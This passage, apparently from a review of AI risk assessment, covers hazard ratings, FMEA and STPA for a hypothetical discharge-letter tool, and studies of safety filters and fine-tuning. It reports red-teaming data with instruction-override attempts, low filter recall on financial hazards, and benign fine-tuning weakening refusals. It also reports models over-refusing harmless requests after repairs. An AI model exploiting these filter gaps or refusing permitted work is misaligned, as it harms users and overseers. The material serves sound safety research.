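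The rating changed from 2B to 2C. The number stayed the same because a security hole that gets past the checks affects as many people as before. A 2C risk is still "undesirable", so the decision was left to senior management. The change from B to C was an estimate, and Khlaaf and colleagues leave open how much each control reduces the risk.

Another hazard is malicious use of Codex to help build a safety-critical system, such as a weapon, from a high-level description. The team rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not handle anything beyond "tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". They proposed limiting the number of requests per user and the model's ability to write nested or helper functions, and lowered the rating to 3E. It isn't obvious why these limits would make a weapon less deadly rather than harder to build. Both ratings count as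 acceptable with review, so the decision depends entirely on the judgment that the hazard is improbable.

By 2026 the stated reason for that E no longer held, since coding agents can work across many files. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account of porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust describes work on a whole program, not just a single function. Changing the E to a D would make the original rating 1D, which is undesirable, and changing it to a C would make it 1C, which is unacceptable.

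An analyst could still defend the E on other grounds. A weapons system also takes materials, test sites and specialist knowledge, and a model may refuse to help. But the 2022 entry contains only the argument from narrow abilities, so someone would still have to make and check this other argument. None of this is evidence that anyone has built such a system with a language model.

Khlaaf and colleagues anticipated that the risk might rise as the model advanced, and prescribed continuous evaluation of its abilities. They had noticed Codex writing simple helper functions, which they thought might be an early sign of larger-scale programming. A rating that depends on what a model cannot yet do needs to be reassessed for every new model, and a company that files it away may not notice when it is out of date.

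Ability tests alone can't justify a high or low risk rating. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that ability scores are only inputs to a risk model. An analyst also needs to trace how the ability could lead to harm and estimate how likely each step is.

Heidy Khlaaf, the lead author, later called the six sources too general to lead an analyst to hazards systematically (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). For example, an analyst considering "human health" might not think of a discharge letter that omits a patient's allergy. Older engineering methods offer more of a procedure.

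### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process and tries to predict how each step could fail. The introduction to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how radiotherapy departments do this. People from several professions work through the map together and score each failure for how likely it is, how hard it would be to detect, and how severe the result would be if nobody detected it. Teams commonly multiply the scores to decide which failures to address first.

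For the tool that drafts discharge letters, part of the analysis might look like this, with invented scores from 1 to 10:

| Step | Possible failure | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software gathers the patient's record | It doesn't search the allergy database | 5 | 9 | 8 | 360 |
| Model drafts the letter | It drops the line about the allergy | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |
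| Doctor checks the draft | The doctor approves it unread | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Software sends the letter | It goes to the patient's former family doctor | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |

The exercise is useful mostly for its second column. Using the map, someone has to ask where the record comes from, which a team concentrating on the model might never ask. The products are only rough guides, since a failure that is certain to kill but rare and easy to spot (1 × 10 × 3 = 30) would rank last in this table.

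Khlaaf thinks the method is unsuitable for AI. It comes from hardware safety, where parts wear out at random and engineers know the failure rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. For example, an unconnected allergy database affects every patient whose allergy is stored only there. Khlaaf also objects that an analysis of individual parts misses problems that arise from how they work together.

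The objection is strongest against analyses of components. Radiotherapy teams apply the method to a whole workflow, including what people do. This is sensible because the American Association of Physicists in Medicine reported that errors in radiotherapy came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software. But a table of steps can still miss a hazard that arises between two steps when both go as planned.

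Likelihood scores are also a problem for language models because they are mostly guesses before release, though testing helps. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examines cases in which a system for reviewing patients' medicines had gone wrong. The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types, and a clinician graded the likely harm if someone followed each recommendation without further review. A team could put those types into the second column of its own table, but the researchers needed a working system and real patient records to find them.

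### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) aims to identify hazards that arise even when every part works as planned. Nancy Leveson developed it in the late 2000s, according to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control, in which people and software give instructions and receive information in return. Accidents happen when one of them gives the wrong instruction or lacks the information to give the right one.

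*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) sets out four steps. The analysis below applies them to the discharge letter. In this made-up hospital, the tool drafts the letter, a doctor edits and approves it, and software sends it to the family doctor. The hospital's IT team chooses the template and the records the tool can search.

The first step is to define losses, hazards and constraints. Suppose the hospital wants to prevent three losses:

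- L1: a patient suffers injury or dies.
- L2: a patient misses a treatment they need.
- L3: private information reaches someone with no right to it.

A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Analysts note which losses each hazard could cause:

- H1: the family doctor relies on a letter that lacks information needed for treatment (L1, L2).
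- H2: the family doctor relies on a letter that contains false information (L1, L2).
- H3: the letter arrives too late to affect treatment (L1, L2).
- H4: the letter reaches the wrong person (L3).

They then turn each hazard into a constraint. For H1, one constraint could be that every letter leaving the hospital must have an entry on allergies, even if the entry is "none known".

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Instructions run downwards, such as when the IT team configures the tool or the doctor edits and approves the draft. Information runs back up, such as when the doctor sees the draft or staff report faults to the IT team.

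Drawing the diagram can reveal the missing connection. The tool needs allergy data to write the allergy entry, so whoever draws the diagram has to ask where the hospital keeps that data and draw an arrow from there to the tool. A pharmacist could answer immediately, but if nobody in the room knows about the separate database, the analysts may draw the arrow from the main patient record and carry on with an inaccurate diagram. The diagram also shows that the IT team learns about omissions only if somebody notices and reports them.

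The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines these as actions that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Analysts consider four ways each action in the diagram could be unsafe. They leave out causes and existing safeguards at this step so that they don't dismiss a possibility too early.

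| What goes wrong | Doctor approves the letter | IT team switches the tool off after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The action doesn't happen | The family doctor never learns of a new heart drug | The tool keeps producing letters without allergies |
| The action happens and is unsafe | The doctor approves a letter that omits the allergy | The ward has no other way to send urgent letters |
| The timing or order is wrong | The doctor approves the letter before a nurse records the allergy | A week's letters have already gone out |
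| The duration is wrong | Not applicable, since approval takes an instant | The team switches the tool back on before testing the repair |

The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why someone would take the unsafe action. A careful doctor might approve a letter that omits an allergy because the template has no heading for allergies, so nothing looks blank. The doctor might also be covering for a colleague and never have met the patient, or might wrongly assume that the new software searches the allergy database because the hospital's previous software did. These explanations call for different remedies, since a compulsory heading would fix the template but would not correct the doctor's assumption about the software.

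The analysts then add the remedy to the diagram and repeat the process. If the software blocks every letter without an allergy entry, a hurried doctor may type "none known" to get past the block. The letter would then contain a false statement, which is arguably worse than a missing entry.

The model in this example may have worked perfectly, accurately summarising everything it received. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report something similar from a real project in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. They applied STPA and a related method to a robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found arose without any component failing, from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading what the system was doing. Their robot isn't a language model, but a doctor who thinks the software has checked for allergies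 is misreading a system in much the same way.

Some published hazard analyses cover AI systems in specialised work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines a software engineer who gives a model tasks through a chat window and can shut it down. The unsafe actions it lists include failing to shut the model down when it stops responding and waiting until it has refused several commands. They also include shutting the model down when it is working normally or before it is clear that anything is wrong. A plain instruction to "stop the model if in doubt" would therefore reduce some hazards but increase others.

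The nearest medical example, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, lists five hazards, including that clinicians rely too heavily on the software and that they distrust it too much. Listing both is useful because a remedy for one could easily worsen the other. The matching constraints are less helpful. "Clinician must not rely too heavily" on the system only restates the hazard as an order, and a hospital cannot build that order into its software.

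In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used three real cases to turn STPA into a guideline for AI systems, and tried the guideline out with graduate students. They conclude that the method applies readily to AI. This is good evidence that people can carry out such an analysis. But none of these projects compared an analysis from before release with what later went wrong, which would be necessary to learn how many hazards the method misses.

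### The operational design domain

Every STPA diagram describes a particular system in a particular place, but a developer of general-purpose models has no such system to describe. Makers of self-driving cars faced a smaller version of this problem, because a car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. They therefore write down the conditions in which the car should work properly, such as road types and weather, and call this description the operational design domain.

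Khlaaf proposes the same for AI in general, arguing that without such a description nobody can evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft, not a "generic" vehicle for every kind of travel. A company that wants to use one model in several fields should likewise assess the risks of each intended use separately.

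Khlaaf's description has five categories:

- the field of application
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the system processes
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system where the hazard arises, such as the training data or the user interface
- characteristics such as age, disability, language or race that could make some people more vulnerable
- assets such as data, money and equipment

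In one sample entry, the hazard is a skin cancer detector whose training data under-represents some groups. The field is human health, the people are end users, the vector is training data and the characteristic is race. The detector could miss cancers on darker skin, and Khlaaf rates the risk 2B.

The category of people includes nine roles that a "human in the loop" might have, such as correcting errors and providing accountability. Hospitals could easily confuse these two roles for the doctor who approves discharge letters. The doctor only needs to sign the letters to be accountable, but needs time and access to the full record to correct errors in them.

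Assessors should go through all the categories and consider how they interact, which is a lot of work even for one field. Counting only the most detailed entries, Khlaaf lists 16 kinds of people, 17 vectors, 19 characteristics and 7 assets, which makes

16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 36,176

combinations. With all 17 fields of application, there would be 614,992. Choosing one field therefore removes about 94% of the combinations, but the assessors still need judgement to decide which of the rest deserve attention.

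Keeping a language model inside its intended domain is much harder than keeping a car inside its own. A car can detect rain and road markings, and it can slow down or return control to the driver if it reaches the edge of its domain. A chatbot receives only text, which may not include the conditions that matter most. The same question about a maximum dose could come from a pharmacist, a novelist or a frightened parent. Players of AI Dungeon took the fantasy game far outside its intended domain just through what they typed.

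A developer can add a filter to detect requests outside the written domain, but the filter will make mistakes too. Removing the text box, as a hospital could do for discharge letters, is more reliable because users can then no longer type such requests.

For a product that accepts any text, the domain description still tells a buyer which conditions the developer analysed and tested. A hospital that treats children, for example, can see that the evidence covers only adults. But the description can't stop a user from asking about a child, so an analyst should list such requests as separate hazards.

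### General taxonomies and risk cards

Many developers begin with a hazard taxonomy, a fixed list of categories, so that they don't have to list hazards from scratch and can compare test results between models. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reproduces two general taxonomies. The one by Weidinger and colleagues divides the risks of language models into six areas with 21 entries, including toxic language, leaks of private information and help with fraud. The one by Shelby and colleagues lists 20 harms under five themes, including economic loss and reduced health.

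These lists do cover the omitted allergy. Weidinger and colleagues include material harm from "false or poor information", with medicine and law as examples. But that entry also covers a wrong dose, an invented court case and a misread scan, so a tester would still have to work out what to look for.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a taxonomy for safety tests that includes a category called "specialized advice", which covers fields such as medicine, finance and law. The category is sensible for an ordinary chatbot, whose developer may want to know whether it gives medical advice without suggesting a doctor. But a product for doctors is meant to give specialised advice, so nearly every answer would fall into the category, whether good or dangerous. A discharge letter that omits an allergy, on the other hand, may contain no advice at all, in which case the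 category would not catch the omission. Filters built on general categories are therefore worth testing separately in fields such as finance.

A taxonomy for one field can be more precise. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) includes one for chatbots that act as clinicians in text consultations. It combines five existing frameworks for patient safety, including one from the World Health Organization, and clinicians revised it over several rounds until they broadly agreed. It lists 21 risks in six domains, four of which deal with how patients communicate, from leaving something out by accident to making things up. These domains would cover a patient who forgets to mention a penicillin allergy. But an analyst using a list built around patients' behaviour would probably not think of a hospital whose software doesn't search the allergy database.

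Derczynski and colleagues think general taxonomies are too broad for assessing one product, while documents about one model are too narrow, since other models may share its risks. They propose risk cards, each of which describes a single risk in enough detail for people to reuse it elsewhere. Their starter set came from a survey of the literature, and anyone can add or edit cards. A card for the discharge letter might contain the following:

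| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A discharge letter omits a drug allergy |
| Place in a taxonomy | Material harm from false or poor information |
| Who could suffer, and how | The patient: physical injury. The hospital: legal claims |
| Evidence | NHS England lists missing critical information as a hazard of AI scribes |
| Conditions for harm | The reader prescribes drugs and has no other record of the allergy |
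| Example | A patient record with a penicillin allergy, and a drafted letter without it |

The line about conditions is the most useful because it lets another hospital decide whether the card applies. If that hospital's family doctors can all see a shared allergy record, the risk is much lower. Derczynski and colleagues advise against naming the model in the example, since models change quickly and the next version may produce different output.

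Risk cards are useful for sharing what people already know about risks. Each card requires evidence of harm or at least a realistic scenario, so someone must think of a risk before anyone can write a card for it.

### Language models as aids to hazard analysis

All these methods take time and depend on what the analysts think of. A language model can produce suggestions quickly and is trained on text about many fields, so several groups have tested whether it can help.

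Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, gave ChatGPT a written description of a water heater and asked whether particular control actions could make the water dangerously hot. They asked 78 questions across three versions of the heater, each more complicated than the last, and both researchers graded every word of the replies. They found that 64% of the replies contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect.

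ChatGPT's replies got worse as the water heater got more complicated. The share of words in incorrect text rose from about 11% for the simplest version to about 36% for the most complicated. One reply included the false claim that the inflow valve had no effect on the temperature of the outgoing water. Even the most complicated version, a tank with some valves and a heat exchanger, was far simpler than a hospital. But the model dates from early 2023, so the error rates are a poor guide to 2026 models.

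Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides the ones they had listed. In trials without that statement, it had suggested others, such as the water freezing in the tank. This restriction made sense for an experiment about control actions, but it means that the percentages don't measure how well the model finds new hazards.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of people with an interest in the product. Analysing the hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost under two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the chatbot could recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without a systematic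 analysis.

The same list includes the lack of a central dashboard and a failure to personalise recommendations. For their worked example, Hong and colleagues designed remedies for those two hazards and for users' inability to withdraw consent, but not for the dangerous trails. They chose the three as illustrations, but a busy team could make the same choice in a real analysis. A model can produce a thousand hazards for two dollars, but people still have to do the more expensive work of deciding which ones matter. Hong and colleagues warn that developers without safety training may analyse hazards more superficially and rely too much on the model.

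Comparing a model's suggestions with a list that experts have already made is more informative. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison for the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for planning radiotherapy. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers used four models to suggest ways the workflow could fail, to see whether the models could add to the experts' own analysis.

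Comparing the experts' list of hazards with the models' can reveal gaps in the experts' list, but it can't show that the combined list is complete, since both may have missed the same hazards.

Models can also draft hazard analyses, though not reliably. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) found that models could correctly generate over half of the key content of a failure analysis for industrial equipment. An engineer would have to supply the rest and find the mistakes. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype assistant that draws on a database of known failures, and concludes that the assistant needed stronger safeguards against invented answers.

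A model's information about its users' workplace is also limited to what they provide. It might well suggest that a hospital could keep allergy records in a separate database, since many texts about hospital software discuss such problems, but someone at the hospital still has to check whether that hospital does. Diemert and Weber point out that even a wrong reply can help if it exposes something the analysts forgot to include in their description.

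Using a language model to analyse hazards adds another system that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. Its control structure includes the language model, software that validates the model's output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls what the tool exports, and the engineer on call. Like the doctor with the discharge letter, the engineer has to approve a fluent document that may be missing its most important line.

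## Tests of models and safety filters in specialised fields

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often each failure happens or whether the safeguards around the model would catch it. Testers find out by running the system on prepared inputs and marking the outputs. This is quicker and safer than trying the product on patients or clients, but the findings depend heavily on which inputs the testers choose and how they mark the outputs.

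### General safety filters on financial questions

Many developers use a guardrail, a separate filter that tries to detect unsafe inputs to or outputs from their model. Several guardrails are free to download, but their makers designed them for a general audience. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang et al., 2025) tests how well four of them work in finance.

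The researchers work at Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software. They first wrote a hazard taxonomy for firms that invest money, firms that arrange trades, and firms that sell technology to both. It has 14 categories. Several, such as offensive language and personal information, would suit almost any chatbot, but others come from financial rules:

- "Financial services impartiality" covers advice on what to buy or sell, price forecasts, and suggestions of brokers or trading partners.
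- "Financial services misconduct" covers non-public information, coordination between market participants, price manipulation and bribery.
- "Confidential disclosure" covers the release of sensitive business or personal information.

Two more categories leave room for the rules of a particular country and the needs of a particular product.

The same chatbot output can be a hazard for one firm and ordinary business for another. An investment manager's job is to give advice, so its chatbot may well recommend a fund. If a software vendor's chatbot does the same, the vendor may unintentionally become a provider of financial advice. General hazard taxonomies don't make this distinction. Under the MLCommons taxonomy, financial advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, but a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for a broker.

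Gehrmann and colleagues included only hazards that a reader can recognise in the text itself and excluded the general quality of the answers. A well-written portfolio summary that omits the client's pledged bonds would therefore probably pass. The taxonomy also doesn't cover market-wide hazards, such as many investors relying on the same biased model.

The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people deliberately tried to make systems misbehave. The systems answered questions about finance using news and company filings. Some participants had a background in finance and others in security or AI engineering. At least three trained annotators labelled each item, and the majority label was used. The data consisted of 10,400 inputs, of which 5,898 were unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, of which 772 were unsafe. There were fewer outputs than inputs partly because the systems' safeguards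 blocked some answers.

Finance experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that the systems ought to answer. A good filter should let all of them through.

The four filters were Llama Guard, its successor Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma. Each is a language model with a prompt that describes the categories it should detect. The researchers ran each filter with its default prompt and again with one expanded to cover the financial categories. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter caught.

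| Filter | Prompt | Recall on inputs | Recall on outputs | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Default | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard | Expanded | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Default | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Expanded | 0.23 | 0.13 | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | Default | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| AEGIS | Expanded | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Default | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
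| ShieldGemma | Expanded | 0.35 | 0.25 | 32.8% |

With default prompts, Llama Guard 3 did best. It caught about 1,300 of the 5,898 unsafe inputs, a recall of 0.22, and about 93 of the 772 unsafe outputs, which are what a client would read.

Outputs are harder to assess, partly because they tend to be long and nuanced. An answer can also look harmless when read without the question. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of an answer saying that a certain company "is great at that", which is a problem only if the question was which accounting firm to use to avoid audits.

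Expanding the prompt did not help much. ShieldGemma's recall on inputs rose from 0.10 to 0.35, but it then flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions. Llama Guard's recall fell. AEGIS improved slightly and flagged only about two more ordinary questions than before. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had tied the filters to their original categories, so describing new ones in the prompt made little difference.

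Almost every setup missed the question "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks large US companies). Only ShieldGemma with the expanded prompt did well on questions of this kind, catching 73% of them. Every setup missed a question about how to keep a company's breaches of environmental and social standards out of a quarterly disclosure.

The test included categories that the filters were never meant to cover, but the filters also did worse than expected on hazards they were supposed to detect, such as violence, drugs and self-harm. Their performance was measured by F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe) and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.94 on its makers' own test data but scored 0.34 here. ShieldGemma fell from 0.83 to 0.55 and AEGIS from 0.76 to 0.58. Different definitions of the category explain some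 of the drop, but not most of it in the researchers' view. The filters still worked well on inputs that closely matched their original categories, such as questions about crime or racial discrimination.

### What these rates would mean in use

Gehrmann and colleagues point out that even a 1% false positive rate can make a filter unusable. Suppose that one in 10,000 queries is malicious. A filter that flags 1% of harmless queries will then flag about 100 of them for every malicious query, even if it never misses an attack.

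The same calculation works for the filters in the test. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of queries that are unsafe, then the number of harmless queries flagged for each unsafe one caught is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*r* × *p*).

The result depends greatly on *p*, as the following table shows for two assumed values.

| Filter | If 1 query in 10,000 is unsafe | If 1 query in 20 is unsafe |
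|---|---|---|
| Imaginary filter: 1% false positives, perfect recall | 100 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, default prompt | 91 | 0.2 |
| ShieldGemma, expanded prompt | about 9,400 | 18 |

The first column is roughly right if only attackers send unsafe queries. But under the financial taxonomy, an honest customer's question about whether to buy a fund is also unsafe, and such questions could easily make up more than one query in 20 in a product for investors. Llama Guard 3's false alarms would then be tolerable, though it would still miss 78% of unsafe queries if its recall were the same as in the test.

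To judge whether a filter is good enough, a developer needs to know its recall, its false positive rate and how common unsafe queries are. Before release, the last of these is mostly a guess. The false positive rate is also uncertain. By the 3/*n* rule, a filter that flags none of 649 harmless questions in a test could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.46%. If one query in 10,000 were malicious, that would mean up to about 46 false alarms for each malicious query.

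Some questions are unsafe only by general standards. An analyst researching a company may need to know whether it has used child labour. A general filter might block the question, but finance experts would probably consider it appropriate.

The study is limited because all its data came from one company's systems and the red-teamers' instructions influenced which hazards they tried. The data included only 10 unsafe inputs in the discrimination category, but 1,687 that were attempts to override the system's instructions. The researchers didn't include a separate filter that the makers of Llama Guard 3 had released for such attempts. They tested only open filters available by early 2025, so the results provide little evidence about newer or commercial filters, or about filters trained on financial examples. But the results are good evidence that a filter's score on its makers' own test is a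 poor predictor of its performance in another field.

### How ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour

Adapting a model can make it less safe, which makes safety filters more important. A fine-tuned model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original did, even if all the new training examples are harmless.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets, neither of which contained safety-related questions. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Each fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of them than the original had.

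The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the random parts of training. In the most extreme case, the share of requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. A company that trains and tests its model only once could easily mistake a lucky result for evidence that its method is safe.

A higher score on this test doesn't always mean a model is more dangerous. Some of the 440 requests ask for medical, legal or financial advice, which a product for doctors or bankers may be designed to give. The test also records whether the model fulfilled a request without measuring how harmful the answer was. Fraser and colleagues found that one model had fulfilled a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply.

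The most common explanation for the loss of safety is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at something it learned earlier because training on a new task changes the weights that the earlier behaviour depended on. To test whether new content was responsible, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions the same but replaced the human-written answers with answers from the model itself. Fine-tuning on these answers reduced safety far less. This suggests that the loss comes mainly from the content or format of new examples, rather than from the training process itself.

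Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found large losses in safety that varied by task. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after training on programming, and 6.2% after learning to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

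Since the researchers did the safety training themselves, with 10,000 examples, the model may have been more fragile than a commercial one. Even so, the damage varied between tasks, and a developer can't assume that a harmless-looking task like mathematics will do less than another.

Similarity between the original safety data and later training data may also matter. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety weakened more when the two were similar.

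*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Llama 2 with a medical fine-tune of it. Both models had an internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests, but in the medical model it was roughly a quarter weaker and separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly. If this is typical, fine-tuning weakens refusal behaviour without erasing it, which would make it easier to restore.

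### Medical, legal and financial fine-tuning

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models on medical exam questions, legal cases and contracts, and financial questions and news. He fine-tuned each model three times on each field. This data is closer to what a hospital or a bank would use to train a model than general questions and school mathematics are.

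The first measure was TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions to which models often give fluent but false answers. A higher score is better. The second was the share of 200 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. The table gives averages for the two models that had safety training before fine-tuning. The third, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning.

| Model | Field | TruthfulQA, before and after | Harmful requests not refused, before and after |
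|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare | 0.531 → 0.462 | 1.5% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Legal | 0.531 → 0.523 | 1.5% → 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Finance | 0.531 → 0.475 | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | 0.434 → 0.408 | 8.5% → 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Legal | 0.434 → 0.456 | 8.5% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 0.434 → 0.456 | 8.5% → 11.2% |

The worst case was Gemma-2 after medical training, which failed to refuse about 24 of 200 harmful requests, up from 3 before the training. Legal training barely affected the same model. Llama 3.2 became slightly more truthful after legal and financial training, but it also refused a little less often. A team that ran only the truthfulness test would therefore have concluded that the legal and financial versions were improvements.

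The first version of the paper reported that Llama 3.2 failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure was 10.2%. The scoring program had looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the model had written with a curly one. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would probably have revealed the mistake.

The corrected figures are also limited. Paramkusham counted anything that wasn't a refusal, including useless answers, and hadn't yet run formal significance tests. The models have between 1 and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial health products.

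A larger comparison found no consistent effect of medical training. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) simulated a robot that looks after hospital patients, with a language model choosing its actions. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medicine. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

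Fourteen of the models were medical fine-tunes, which the researchers compared with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models violated the principles 3.4 percentage points less often on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the fourteen were safer than their counterparts, including the UltraMedical models and the larger version of MedGemma. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, the Aloe models and the smaller version of MedGemma were less safe.

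An average change near zero can hide large changes in both directions, so a hospital can't use it to predict how its own model will change. A model with "medical" in its name isn't necessarily safer for medical work. Other differences between models were much larger. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with public weights. Among those with public weights, newer and larger models did better.

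The researchers tested only the models' plans, without physical robots or patients. Some of the instructions are also not clearly harmful. One told the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which a nurse might have a good reason to ask for. The researchers checked only a small sample of 45 judgments by hand and found them broadly consistent with their own.

These studies mostly measure whether a model refuses requests that it should refuse. A request to draft a discharge letter is legitimate, so a model can pass every refusal test and still leave the patient's allergy out of the letter. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its old letters would need a separate test for omissions.

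### Attempts at repair

One way to prevent forgetting is to include some of the old material in the new training. Alssum and colleagues got their best overall results with a method called Dark Experience Replay. Before fine-tuning, they stored some harmful requests from the safety training, together with the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to possible next words. During fine-tuning, they then minimised

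error on the new task + *λ* × (current scores − stored scores)²,

where *λ* determines how much weight the old behaviour gets. The second term grows as the model's responses to harmful requests drift away from what they were. For mathematics, 250 stored examples were enough alongside 5,000 new ones.

Compliance with harmful requests fell from 66.0% to 0.5% after mathematics training and from 46.4% to 0.5% after programming training. The model did slightly worse at its new tasks. For example, it solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a harder version of the experiment, in which some of the new training data were harmful, models trained with this method refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% for models given ordinary fine-tuning.

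Paramkusham also tried replay, but it raised the share of harmful requests that the two safety-trained models didn't refuse by a further 9.6 percentage points on average, and by almost 45 points for Gemma-2 in healthcare. This is probably because the replayed "safety" examples were mostly ordinary helpful answers. When he trained Gemma-2 on such examples alone, the share it didn't refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. His replay runs also used much more legal and financial data than the runs he compared them with, so the cause is harder to isolate in those fields.

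He tried two other repairs. One trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers and had almost no effect, because the model barely learned to tell them apart. The other combined the specialised model with separate safety training, which left refusals roughly unchanged but lowered Gemma-2's truthfulness score by about another 0.04.

Chhabra and colleagues did no further training. They took the internal refusal signal from the original model and strengthened it in the fine-tuned one, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests. They tested this method on five publicly available fine-tuned models, using harmful requests from each model's field.

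| Fine-tuned model | Complied before repair | Complied after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

Four of the five models improved a great deal. The fifth, the financial version of Llama 2, changed by only about two of the 142 test requests. The repair hardly affected answers to ordinary requests. Each model's refusal rate on 1,000 harmless instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. The financial version of Gemma 2, which had improved most, lost five points on a general reading test.

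The researchers adjusted the strength of the repair separately for each model, so a company that applied it to a new model might get worse results at first. They also wrote their own legal and financial test requests with the help of a language model, because few standard ones existed.

The simplest repair is to remind the model to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto added such a reminder for the 17 models that had violated the principles most often, and their average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. But the smaller MedGemma model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. A hospital robot that refuses harmless requests, such as fetching water, is useless and might be dangerous in an emergency. Anyone who repairs a model therefore has to test it on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, as with filters.

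### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

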